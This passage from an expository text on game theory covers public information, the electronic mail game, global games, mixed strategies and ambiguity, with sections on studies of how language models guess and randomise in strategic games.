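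Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium when *r* is below 1, so even a slight concern for the truth removes the selection problem in Keynes's competition. How deeply the others think also matters much less than in the guessing game. A beekeeper who assumes that the others charge their own best estimates gives the newspaper a weight of 0.625. One who expects the others to make that assumption gives it 0.656, already close to the limit of 0.667. In this example, each extra step changes the answer by a quarter as much as the last one did, compared with two-thirds as much there. The result assumes that the newspaper's figure is common knowledge, and in some games, such as the electronic mail game, small doubts about that change what people should do.

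An error in the newspaper affects everyone, while private errors cancel out across a population, so Morris and Shin concluded that publishing information can do harm. If *r* = 0.75 and private estimates have a precision of 16, the average squared distance between prices and the honey's true value is 0.0625 with no newspaper. A newspaper with a precision of 1 raises it to 0.08, and only a newspaper with a precision above 8 lowers it. By Morris and Shin's own formula, though, a small improvement in public information can do harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model favours transparency.

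Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found the same pull towards public information across a wide class of economies in which people want to match one another. Under Morris and Shin's formula, people who want to differ, as the water producers did, rely more on their private estimates.

### Language models in guessing games

Language models have read about the two-thirds game, so a model that guesses 0 may be repeating a remembered answer. Testing whether its guess changes with its opponents is more informative. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran this test on 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim told each model that its opponents were humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you", and collected 50 guesses for each version.

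Of the 28 models, 21 guessed lower numbers against AI models than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 in the other two versions. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, did not consistently adjust their guesses to their opponents. In all three versions, the median guess was 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0 for GPT-4.1 nano.

A guess of 20 against humans is reasonable, since it lies between the targets for Nagel's students and for newspaper readers. The guess of 0 against other AI models is less safe. If GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo played one another and each guessed its median (0, 33 and 50 respectively), the target would be 18.4 and Claude 3 Haiku would win.

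Kim calls the adjustment "self-awareness", but a model could make it just because it learned from its training text that computers are logical and people are not. The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" bears most directly on self-knowledge, and 13 of the 21 models had the same median for both.

People make similar assumptions about AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a three-player version against ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude (Claude 2). Both models named 50. Any human guess below 50 would have won, including a guess of 0 from a player who wrongly expected the models to be rational.

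Other work suggests that models' guesses differ from people's in more than their average. Teo's working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), cites a comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models guessed around 18 and humans around 37. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and concludes that each behaves like a player at one fixed level, which depends on the model's size. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes outputs more random, can spread a model's guesses about as widely as people's. But people's guesses vary because some people reason further than others, and raising the temperature does not reproduce that mixture. In a separate game about contributing to a shared pot, people gave less as the rounds went on, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo takes this as a sign that the models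 do not revise their beliefs about the other players during a game. Teo's models are small by current standards, and Kim's larger ones did respond to a description of their opponents.

A poor guess can come from a wrong belief about the others or from failing to work out the best response to a correct belief. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) removes the first cause by telling each model exactly how deeply its opponents reason before asking for a number. The wording of that description changes when the required depth goes from four steps to five, so any drop in performance there could come from the new wording or the extra step. *BehaviorBench* (2026) keeps the uncertainty about opponents and scores models against recorded guesses by people on MobLab, a platform for economic games. Unlike a comparison with the equilibrium, this scoring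 penalises a model for guessing 0 when the people it faces do not.

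## When knowledge is almost common

The beekeepers' prices depended on the newspaper's figure being common knowledge, which requires infinitely many layers of people knowing what others know. People can confirm only a few of these layers, and in some games even fifty lead to a completely different choice than infinitely many would.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed this with two players whose computers confirm each other's messages automatically. A version with hikers works the same way. Mara and Tom want to meet at a mountain hut, but the path is open on only 40% of days. If it is open and both go, each gains 10. Anyone who goes alone, or goes when the path is closed, loses 20. Anyone who stays home gets 0. On an open day, going is therefore the best response only if the probability that the other person goes is above 2/3.

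Mara can see the path from her window and Tom can't. When the path is open, her phone sends his a message, his phone confirms it, her phone confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. On an open day, the phones send 100 messages on average.

If it were common knowledge that the path was open, there would be an equilibrium in which both go and another in which both stay. With the phones, only staying is left:

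1. If the path is closed, Mara stays at home.
2. If Tom has received nothing, either the path is closed (probability 0.6) or it is open and the first message got lost (0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004). He is more than 99% sure that it is closed, so he stays.
3. Suppose Mara sees an open path but has received no confirmation. Either her message got lost (0.01) or Tom's confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The probability that he received nothing is 0.01/0.0199, or 0.5025, and in that case he stays. The chance that he will go is at most 0.4975, so she stays too.
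4. Suppose Tom has received exactly one message. Either his confirmation got lost or Mara's reply to it did. By the same calculation, the probability that she received no confirmation is 0.5025, and in that case she stays. So he stays.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages, so the two never meet at the hut. After 50 messages each, each knows that the path is open, knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers. But each still thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to be one message behind.

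More reliable phones would not help. If each message gets lost with probability *ε*, the chance that the other person is one message behind is 1/(2 − *ε*), which is more than 1/2 however small *ε* is (Oyama 2015, lecture slides *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*). *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's conclusion to more realistic message timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

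The confirmations keep the hikers from coordinating. If Mara's phone sent one message and Tom's phone sent no confirmation, she would be 99% sure that he had the message. She would expect 9.7 from going if he goes whenever he gets the message, and he would know from the message that she was going. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players in the same way, if messages fail rarely enough. If a mediator sent the hikers separate messages, they could coordinate as long as each message failed less than a third of the time.

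### How a little noise leaves one cut-off

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found in 1993 that small doubts about payoffs can have a similar effect. They studied what they called global games, in which each player sees the true payoffs with a small private error.

Suppose two shopkeepers are each deciding whether to open a branch in a new arcade. If both open, each earns *θ*, which depends on how good the site is. If only one opens, she earns *θ* − 1, and a shopkeeper who doesn't open earns 0. When both know *θ* exactly, both open if *θ* is above 1 and neither opens if *θ* is below 0. Between 0 and 1 there are two equilibria, as in the bank game.

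Now suppose each shopkeeper sees only a private estimate of *θ*, whose error is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, and that every value of *θ* was equally likely beforehand. A shopkeeper whose estimate is *x* expects *θ* to be *x*, so opening is worth *x* minus the probability that the other stays out.

Morris and Shin (2000) solve this game in *Global Games* by deleting strategies in rounds. A shopkeeper whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever she expects the other to do. If her estimate is just above 0, there is almost a 1/2 chance that the other's is below 0, so opening would lose about 1/2 and she stays out. She stays out at every estimate up to 0.148, where the chance that the other's is below 0 has also fallen to 0.148. The other shopkeeper can work this out, so she stays out at estimates somewhat above 0.148, and so on. The same reasoning applies downwards from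 1.

| Rounds of deletion | Stays out below | Opens above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.522 |

Both limits approach 1/2. A shopkeeper whose estimate equals the other's cut-off thinks the other is equally likely to open or stay out, so opening is worth *x* − 1/2. This makes 1/2 the only cut-off that is best for each shopkeeper if the other uses it too.

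With smaller errors, the cut-off is the same but takes more rounds of reasoning to reach. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the first round moves the lower limit only from 0 to 0.027. If the standard deviation is zero, the limits never move and both equilibria remain.

In a game with two players and two actions, the method selects the action that is best if the other player is equally likely to take either. In the bank game, waiting would be worth 65 and withdrawing 80 under that belief, so both depositors withdraw, as in Harsanyi's revised theory. With many players, each acts as if every proportion of the others, from none to all, were equally likely to choose the risky action. Morris and Shin see this as a way to reconcile Harsanyi with Kadane and Larkey, because a player who adopts this belief makes the same choice as one who reasons through every layer.

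Their best-known application is to currencies, in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998). A central bank fixes its exchange rate, and speculators can sell the currency, hoping the bank will abandon the rate. A weak bank abandons it anyway, and a strong one can survive any attack. For a bank in between, an attack succeeds only if enough speculators join, so there are two equilibria if everyone knows exactly how strong the bank is. If each speculator instead observes the bank's strength with a small private error, only one equilibrium remains.

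Suppose an attack needs a share *s* of the speculators, joining costs 1, and each participant receives 5 if the attack succeeds. A speculator at the cut-off thinks every turnout equally likely, so she expects the attack to succeed with probability 1 − *s*, and her expected gain from joining is 5(1 − *s*) − 1. She joins if *s* is below 0.8. If a tax on trading raises the cost to 2, the cut-off falls to 0.6, so the currency survives in more cases. A model with several equilibria does not yield this prediction, because it does not determine whether speculators attack.

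### Other small doubts give other answers

The cut-off of 1/2 depends on the kind of doubt that the shopkeepers have. Suppose they have also both read a public report on the arcade. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, consider a case in which the private errors shrink towards zero, while the public report also becomes more accurate, but more slowly. Under their assumptions, the cut-off *k* approaches the solution of

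*k* = Φ(√π(*k* − *y*)),

where *y* is the report's figure and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the report says 0.6, the cut-off is about 0.29. If it says 0.4, the cut-off is about 0.71. Two shopkeepers who both know that the arcade is worth almost exactly 0.4 will open after the first report and stay out after the second. Their private estimates are far more accurate than the report, but the report tells each of them more about what the other will do.

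The theorem in the paper's title establishes a similar result for games in general. An action is rationalizable if common knowledge of rationality does not rule it out. For any rationalizable action and any number of layers of belief, however large, there is a possible state of mind that almost exactly matches the player's on all those layers and makes that action the only rationalizable one. It stays the only one if beliefs change slightly again. The theorem requires that the game have finitely many actions, and that each action would be the best choice, whatever the others did, under some conceivable payoffs.

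The hikers' phones can also lead to the opposite outcome. Suppose that the path is always open and that, with probability 0.6, there is a festival at the hut, which makes going worth 10 even for someone who goes alone. Mara knows whether there is a festival, and her phone starts the exchange only if there isn't one. This time each message gets lost with probability 0.6. If Tom receives nothing, the probability of a festival is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6), or 0.714, and Mara goes if there is one. Going is therefore worth at least 0.714 × 10 − 0.286 × 20, or 1.43, to him. If Mara receives no confirmation, the probability that Tom received nothing is also 0.714, so she goes as well. The same reasoning applies to each later message, so both go however many messages arrive.

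A hiker who has sent 50 messages in the original game stays at home, while one who has sent 50 in the festival game goes. Yet each knows that the path is open and that there is no festival, knows that the other hiker in their game knows this, and so on for dozens of layers. An interviewer who asked about the first 20 layers would get the same answers from both.

The proof builds such states of mind one layer at a time. If Mara knows that there is no festival but is sure that Tom expects one, she is sure that he will go, so she goes. If she also knows that Tom expects no festival, but believes that he thinks she expects one, she still goes, because she expects him to go in the belief that she will. Each repetition moves the mistaken belief one layer further away.

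The result limits how well an observer can predict a game from the players' beliefs. If the observer has checked 40 layers of beliefs and two actions are still rationalizable, checking the rest might leave only one of them, and it could be either. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only predictions that remain valid despite small mistakes about beliefs are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. For the two depositors, neither "both wait" nor "both withdraw" meets this condition. The problem doesn't arise in games with a single rationalizable outcome, like the one with two water producers.

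Repeated games are even less predictable. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz prove that for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure for herself, some small change in beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones.

### Stricter ideas of a small change

In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) argues that the theorem's condition on payoffs is often too demanding, because it requires dropping every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs. Suppose the hikers have common knowledge that going alone is never better than staying. Then staying is always a best response to expecting the other to stay, so no change in remote beliefs can make going the only rationalizable choice. Doubts about the path could still make staying the only rationalizable choice.

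Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed another restriction in 1997. They count a change as small only if the unusual payoffs are unlikely before anyone learns anything. Rare closures can still keep the hikers at home. If the path is closed on only 1% of days, Tom gives a closure a probability of 0.5025 when he receives nothing, so the original argument still works. But the festival argument works only if a festival is more likely than not. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that this approach suits cases with a real earlier stage, such as an auction in which bidders are about to inspect the goods, but they think many situations have no such stage because people arrive with the beliefs they have.

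*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) gives the most general of these replies. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on without end. Common *p*-belief requires every layer but not certainty in each, while 50 messages give near-certainty in the first 50 layers and nothing reliable after that.

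We can check for common *p*-belief without going through the layers. An event is self-evident at level *p* if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief when such an event has happened and guarantees that the fact is true.

If Mara's phone sends one message and Tom's does not reply, the message's arrival is such an event at level 0.99, because Tom is certain of it and Mara is 99% sure. The open path is therefore common 0.99-belief. If the phones instead confirm each message automatically, the open path is never common *p*-belief for any *p* of 1/2 or more, even after a thousand messages.

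Monderer and Samet proved that, under this idea of closeness, a small doubt has only a small effect. In a strict equilibrium, any player who switched alone would do worse. If the payoffs are very likely to be common *p*-belief for a *p* close enough to 1, the game with doubts has an equilibrium in which the players almost always make the same choices as in the strict equilibrium. How close *p* must be depends on the payoffs. The hikers need a *p* of 2/3. The depositors need a *p* of 0.8 to keep waiting, since waiting is a depositor's best response when the other withdraws with a probability below 0.2.

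An observer can't measure a depositor's fortieth-order belief, but can find out whether a bank announced that it was sound to depositors in a crowded room or wrote to each of them separately. The theorem shows only that waiting is still an equilibrium after a public announcement. A run is also still an equilibrium, so the selection problem remains.

### Players who stop after a few steps

The arguments about phones and shopkeepers depend on people following a chain of reasoning to its end, and most players in the guessing games did not do this. If Tom assumes that Mara goes whenever she sees an open path, he goes once he has received one message. If Mara expects this, she goes once she has his confirmation. If Tom expects her to wait for it, he waits for a second message from her. Each extra step of reasoning requires one more message. Hikers who stop at four steps or fewer need at most the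 first four messages. All four arrive on 96% of open days, so these hikers usually meet.

Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, use this kind of limit to reply to the structure theorem. If players think there is even a small chance that others reason only to a limited depth, several actions can remain rationalizable when beliefs change slightly.

Limited reasoning also weakens the prediction of a single cut-off. If shopkeepers' estimates have errors of 0.1 and they stop after three rounds of deletion, they have settled what to do only when their estimate is below 0.314 or above 0.686. More accurate estimates widen the range in which they are undecided after three rounds, so the theory's sharpest prediction, for almost perfect information, requires the most reasoning.

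### Cut-offs in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested the currency-attack game in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers ran 25 sessions of 15 students each in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Some of the 345 students came twice. The instructions never mentioned speculation.

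In each situation, 15 participants each chose between A, which paid a sure amount of 20 or 50, and B, which paid a number *Y* if enough people chose B and nothing otherwise. The computer drew *Y* at random between 10 and 90. Under a strict rule, B needed at least (80 − *Y*)/4 people, or 9 when *Y* was 44. Under a lenient rule, it needed at least 0.15 × (80 − *Y*) people, or 6 when *Y* was 44. In 13 sessions, everyone saw *Y* itself. In the other 12, each person saw a private number within 10 of *Y*. Each session had two stages, one for each sure amount, and each stage had eight rounds of ten situations.

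When everyone sees *Y*, any cut-off from the sure amount up to 76 is an equilibrium under the strict rule, or up to about 73 under the lenient one. Everyone earns the most at the lowest cut-off. With private hints, the theory predicts a single cut-off. The table shows the average value of *Y* above which B succeeded, for first-time participants. Only two sessions of each kind used the lenient rule.

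| Sure amount | Rule | Best cut-off for everyone | Predicted with private hints | Observed with private hints | Observed when all saw *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | strict | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 20 | lenient | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 50 | strict | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |
| 50 | lenient | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |

The prediction is roughly right when the sure amount is 20 and about 8 to 11 too high when it is 50. As predicted, a higher sure amount and a stricter rule both raised the cut-off. An earlier test by Antonio Cabrales, Nagel and Roc Armenter also found little difference between public and private information, but its game had only five possible states.

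Groups remained predictable with public information, although in theory it allows many equilibria. In the nine strict-rule sessions with a sure amount of 20 and new participants, cut-offs ranged from about 33 to 48, much narrower than the 20 to 76 that equilibrium allows. Groups that saw *Y* also coordinated more cleanly: a single value separated every success of B from every failure in 24 of their 26 stages, compared with 9 of the 24 stages with private hints. Cut-offs were on average 2.45 lower in groups that saw *Y* than in those with private hints, which made a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely.

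About 92% of the choices by new participants fitted a sensible cut-off. Using a cut-off takes little reasoning, because it is also the best response to people who choose at random. Someone who thinks each of the others will choose B with probability 2/3 should have cut-offs of 40.0, 23.5, 52.0 and 50.0 in the table's four cases, close to those observed in groups that saw *Y*. Heinemann and colleagues warn that they chose 2/3 after seeing the data, so the fit is not a fair test.

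Someone could use these records to predict how another group of students would play the same game, without any information about anyone's higher-order beliefs. But a group's recent experience also mattered. When the sure amount was 20, groups that had just played with 50 had cut-offs about 5 lower than groups that started with 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that the first stage, in which B needed fewer people, had made participants more confident that the others would choose B.

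## Deliberate unpredictability

The hikers and shopkeepers wanted to be predicted, because each did better when the other guessed right. Other players want to be unpredictable. A kicker taking a penalty does worse if the goalkeeper knows where the ball will go, and a tax office that announced which returns it would check would catch few cheats. Such players can gain by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. The forecaster who faced the health agency randomised for the same reason.

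### Odds that come from the other player's payoffs

In the version of matching pennies below, Ann wants the two coins to match and Ben wants them to differ. The payoffs are unequal, in the same proportions as in a game that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested in 2001. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Ben's.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: heads | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
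| Ann: tails | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Ann always shows heads, Ben will show tails. Ann will then switch to tails, and Ben will switch to heads. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium.

Suppose Ann shows heads with probability *p*. Ben expects 2 − *p* from heads and 1 + *p* from tails, which are equal only when *p* is 1/2. If Ben shows heads with probability *q*, Ann expects 1 + 7*q* from heads and 2 − *q* from tails, which are equal only when *q* is 1/8. In the only equilibrium, Ann shows heads half the time and Ben shows heads one time in eight.

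Each player's odds therefore depend on the other's payoffs. If Ann's prize for matching on heads rose from 8 to 80, she would still show heads half the time, but Ben would show heads only one time in 80.

In equilibrium, heads and tails are each worth 1.875 to Ann. She would do just as well by always showing heads, so she has no reason of her own to choose odds of 1/2. Her odds matter because they affect what Ben would do. If he knew that she showed heads 60% of the time, he would always show tails, because tails would be worth 1.6 to him and heads only 1.4. A published forecast of 1/2 for Ann and 1/8 for Ben gives neither player a reason to make it true or false. Any other pair of odds would give at least one of them a reason to make the forecast false.

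### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern's 1928 thesis used a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story as an example of two people endlessly trying to outguess each other. He and the mathematician John von Neumann solved it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and the only stop on the way is Canterbury. Professor Moriarty is following him and will kill him if they get off at the same station. The table gives Moriarty's payoffs, and Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains.

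| | Holmes: Dover | Holmes: Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty: Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty: Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, he expects a payoff of 40 whatever Holmes does. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, he expects to lose 40 whatever Moriarty does. If both do this, they meet with probability 0.48.

Because one man's gain is the other's loss, each has a positive reason to randomize. Moriarty's odds guarantee him an expected 40, while a plan to go to Dover guarantees him only 0, and a plan to go to Canterbury could leave him with a loss of 50. Sass (2013), in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, recounts an argument from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose you have to write down your strategy before you play, and your opponent's spy may read it. If you write "Dover", your opponent can beat you, but if you write down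 the right odds, he learns nothing he can use.

### Three accounts of what a mixed strategy is

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a mixed strategy as the use of a real device, such as a coin or a die. But people seldom toss coins before they act, and if they are indifferent between their options, it isn't clear why they would.

John Harsanyi offered another account in 1973, now called purification. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a small private liking or dislike for heads, and each knows only their own. It changes their payoff from showing heads by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. In equilibrium, Ann shows heads whenever her amount is above about −0.007, and Ben does so whenever his is above about 0.075. Neither randomises, and each almost always has a definite preference. To anyone who can't see these amounts, Ann seems to show heads with probability 0.537 and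 Ben with probability 0.126. If the amounts range only from −0.01 to 0.01, the probabilities are 0.504 and 0.125, almost exactly the equilibrium odds in the game without these amounts.

Robert Aumann and others dropped both the device and the private differences. On their account, Ann shows heads or tails, and the probability of 1/2 is Ben's credence that she will show heads. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem about players' conjectures uses this reading.

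All three accounts predict that Ann will play heads about half the time, but they differ on whether more evidence could help someone predict a particular choice. If Ann tosses a fair coin, an observer who knows this should have a credence of 1/2 in heads, and nothing he can learn before the toss will improve his prediction. If she acts on a private preference, anyone who discovers it can predict her choice. If the 1/2 is only Ben's credence, a friend who knows Ann better could reasonably be 90% sure of what she will do.

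### Odds that nobody can state

A player can also use a device with unknown odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Ellsberg argued that people tend to prefer bets whose odds they know. An imprecise credence is natural for drawing black, although a strict Bayesian would still assign it one number.

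*Ellsberg games* (Riedel and Sass, 2014) lets players base their moves on devices like this urn. Sass suggests imagining that a player orders the urn from an independent laboratory. The player chooses the range of possible odds, and nobody, including the player, knows more than that. Players judge each option by its worst case, like the food seller who didn't know which field the festival would use. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when players can use these devices, but there can be new ones.

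Sass's main example, from Joseph Greenberg, shows how ambiguity can be useful. Two small countries, A and B, each choose war or peace, and a superpower wants peace. If both choose peace, all three get a payoff of 4. If there is a war, the superpower can't tell who started it, but has to punish one country and support the other. A country that starts a war gets 9 if the superpower supports it and 0 if the superpower punishes it.

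Suppose everyone knows that the superpower will punish A with probability *P*. If the other country is peaceful, A expects 9(1 − *P*) from starting a war and B expects 9*P*. These add up to 9, so at least one country expects 4.5 or more, which is better than the 4 it gets from peace. No known value of *P* can therefore deter both countries. In the only Nash equilibrium, war is certain and the superpower expects 0.5.

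Now suppose the superpower uses an urn that gives *P* a value from 0.4 to 0.6. In A's worst case *P* is 0.6, and in B's it is 0.4. Each expects 3.6 from war in its worst case, so both choose peace and the superpower gets 4. Sass connects this with the American mediation between Israel and Egypt after their 1973 war. According to Henry Kissinger's memoirs, the talks succeeded partly because each side feared punishment if they broke down.

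The result depends on how the countries treat uncertainty. If both settled on a credence of 0.5, each would expect 4.5 from starting a war. Howard Raiffa raised a more general objection to Ellsberg in 1961, that a person facing unknown odds can cancel the ambiguity by tossing her own coin. In the pennies game, Ann can show heads with probability 1/8, which gives her an expected 1.875 whatever odds Ben uses. Sass calls this an immunisation strategy. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) similarly proves that an employer who writes a deliberately ambiguous contract can profit from a worker's dislike of ambiguity only if the worker can't randomise. But a coin would not help country A, because peace gives it 4 whatever the superpower's odds are, and any chance of choosing war would only lower its worst case.

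Evidence can turn an imprecise credence about the urn into a sharp one, but it cannot improve a sharp credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads. If the superpower used the same urn in a thousand disputes and punished A in about half of them, the countries could narrow the range of probabilities to roughly 0.47 to 0.53. Starting a war would then be worth about 4.2 even in the worst case, so the ambiguity would no longer deter them. They still could not predict the next punishment with better than even odds.

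A player who wants to stay ambiguous therefore has to keep changing the device or hide its record. Sass gives the example of a tax authority that chooses which returns to inspect by a process so complicated that its own staff can't state the odds, which leaves them with less information to sell for a bribe.

Ambiguity may also help explain what people do in matching pennies. When Goeree and Holt's participants played Ann's role in the game with the prize of 8, 96% chose heads, although the Nash equilibrium is 50%. Sass argues that equilibria with ambiguous odds can account for such results. In one of them, Ann's odds of heads are anywhere from 1/2 to 1 and Ben's are anywhere from 1/8 to 1/2. Ann's range includes the observed 96%, but it also includes 55%. Limited reasoning is a simpler explanation, because a level-1 player, who thinks Ben chooses at random, expects 4.5 from heads and only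 1.5 from tails.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

The theory makes two testable predictions about how people mix. Each action a player mixes should succeed equally often, because otherwise she should use the better one more. Her choices over many rounds should also be independent of one another. Suppose a player shows heads exactly half the time but switches after 60% of rounds. Her totals are right, but an opponent who always expects a switch will predict her correctly 60% of the time.

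According to *Nash at Wimbledon*, students' choices in laboratories usually depart from the equilibrium proportions and depend on their earlier choices. People who try to produce a random sequence tend to switch too often.

Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders studied first serves in championship tennis, where the server has to keep the receiver guessing about the direction. Servers won about as often with serves in either direction, as the theory predicts, but they switched direction too often to be random. In 2007 Hsu, Huang and Tang published results from a broader set of matches that were consistent with both equal win rates and random serves. Much larger datasets have since shown that the direction of a serve depends on earlier serves, even among players ranked number one in the world.

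Such a pattern can arise even in equilibrium. If muscle memory makes some of a player's serves better after others, the probabilities with which she should choose each serve depend on her earlier serves. An opponent can exploit a pattern only if it goes beyond what these changes in skill justify.

Penalty kicks in football are closer to matching pennies. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side at the moment of the kick. These are typical scoring rates for professionals:

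| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the left | 58% | 95% |
| Kick to the right | 93% | 70% |

By the same method, the goalkeeper should go left 42% of the time and the kicker should kick left 38% of the time. In practice, they do so 42% and 40% of the time. At the equilibrium odds, a kicker scores about 80% of the time. If he always kicked right and goalkeepers knew it, he would score 70% of the time, so being unpredictable gains him about one goal in every ten kicks.

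*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) tested individual players. The data cover 1,417 kicks, including those to the centre, from September 1995 to June 2000, mostly in the Spanish, Italian and English leagues. For both kickers and goalkeepers, success rates were statistically the same across each player's strategies. Players' choices were also independent of their previous choices, their opponents' choices and earlier results. Palacios-Huerta believed these were the first real-world data to support both predictions. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose had tested the theory on penalty kicks in 2002, but most of their kickers took five or fewer, so they could only test predictions about groups of players.

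The skill seems to transfer to other settings. *Experientia Docet* (2008) reports that professional players also mixed as the theory predicts in laboratory games, one of which was modelled on a penalty kick. But *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) reports that professionals in baseball and American football did not mix as the theory predicts. A penalty kick is an unusually clean test because it has few options and an immediate result.

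Even in the penalty data, equal success rates and independent choices can't show whether a kicker randomises in his head or follows small private signals, such as how his foot feels that day. Harsanyi's account, in which the kicker follows such signals, predicts the same record as randomising, provided the signals change from kick to kick. If a signal persisted, a goalkeeper could learn it.

### Language models that try to randomise

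Language models can fail to mix when asked to, even though they produce text by drawing each word or part of a word at random from a probability distribution. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability of "1" was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 2 of 100 answers. All eight models chose "0" almost always when the requested probability of "1" was just below 50%, and "1" almost always when it was just above. Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum made almost no difference.

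When the models gave several answers in one reply, the later answers corrected for the earlier ones. This brought the average closer to the target but made the sequences too regular to look random. When the target was 15% and each reply had ten answers, most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than would happen by chance. In a version of matching pennies, the models worked out the right odds but did not play by them.

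In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play the unequal pennies game, with Ann's prize for matching on heads set at 2, 4 or 8 times the base payoff. Three were open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and the others were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model played both roles and started every game in a new conversation. When the prize was 8 times the base payoff and the models reasoned before answering, those in Ann's role chose heads in 95% to 99.7% of games, about as often as Goeree and Holt's participants. An opponent who always showed tails would have earned at least 1.95 a game, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium.

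At a prize of 2, the models chose each side about half the time, which matches both players' equilibrium odds of 1/2. However, Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed the two options, and Gemma 4 chose whichever came first in all 1,440 of its games in Ann's role, so anyone who knew the prompt could predict its choice.

Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning from the games with unequal odds. In all 16 sampled replies from Gemma 4, the model computed the equilibrium and then gave a reason for choosing one action. In one reply, it wrote that in equilibrium it would be tossing a coin, "But since I have to pick one", and chose heads. In a single game against an equilibrium player, this doesn't lower the model's expected payoff, because both actions have the same expected payoff. It becomes a weakness when many copies of a model reason the same way and an opponent has seen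 some of them play. Foster warns that experience against one company's AI system could help an opponent beat another company's, if both use the same model in similar ways.

Showing the models their past choices didn't make them choose randomly. When told to choose each action half the time over ten decisions, five of the six models switched actions after 80% to 99% of their choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas about 12 would if the choices were independent. An opponent who knew this habit could count the first nine choices and predict the tenth with certainty.

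Foster also offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. When told what odds to use, all six models used the tool in nearly every decision and matched those odds about as closely as exact randomising would. The results were less consistent in the game, where the models had to find the odds themselves and could choose whether to use the tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 nearly always used it, and Foster found no statistically clear way to profit from its choices or those of GPT-6 Luna. Against the other four, an opponent who chose the best reply to one half of a model's games would have earned about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff in the other half.

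The models often ignored the tool when a large prize made one action look attractive. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of games when the prize was 2, but in only 7% when the prize was 4 or 8.

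## Learning to predict someone who is learning to predict you

In Foster's tests, an opponent who had studied half of a language model's games could profit in the other half, because the model's habits stayed the same. When two people play each other repeatedly, each studies the other's habits and changes their own in response. If they could still learn from repeated play what to expect, they would not need a theory to choose among the many outcomes that common knowledge of rationality allows.

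### Learning with a grain of truth

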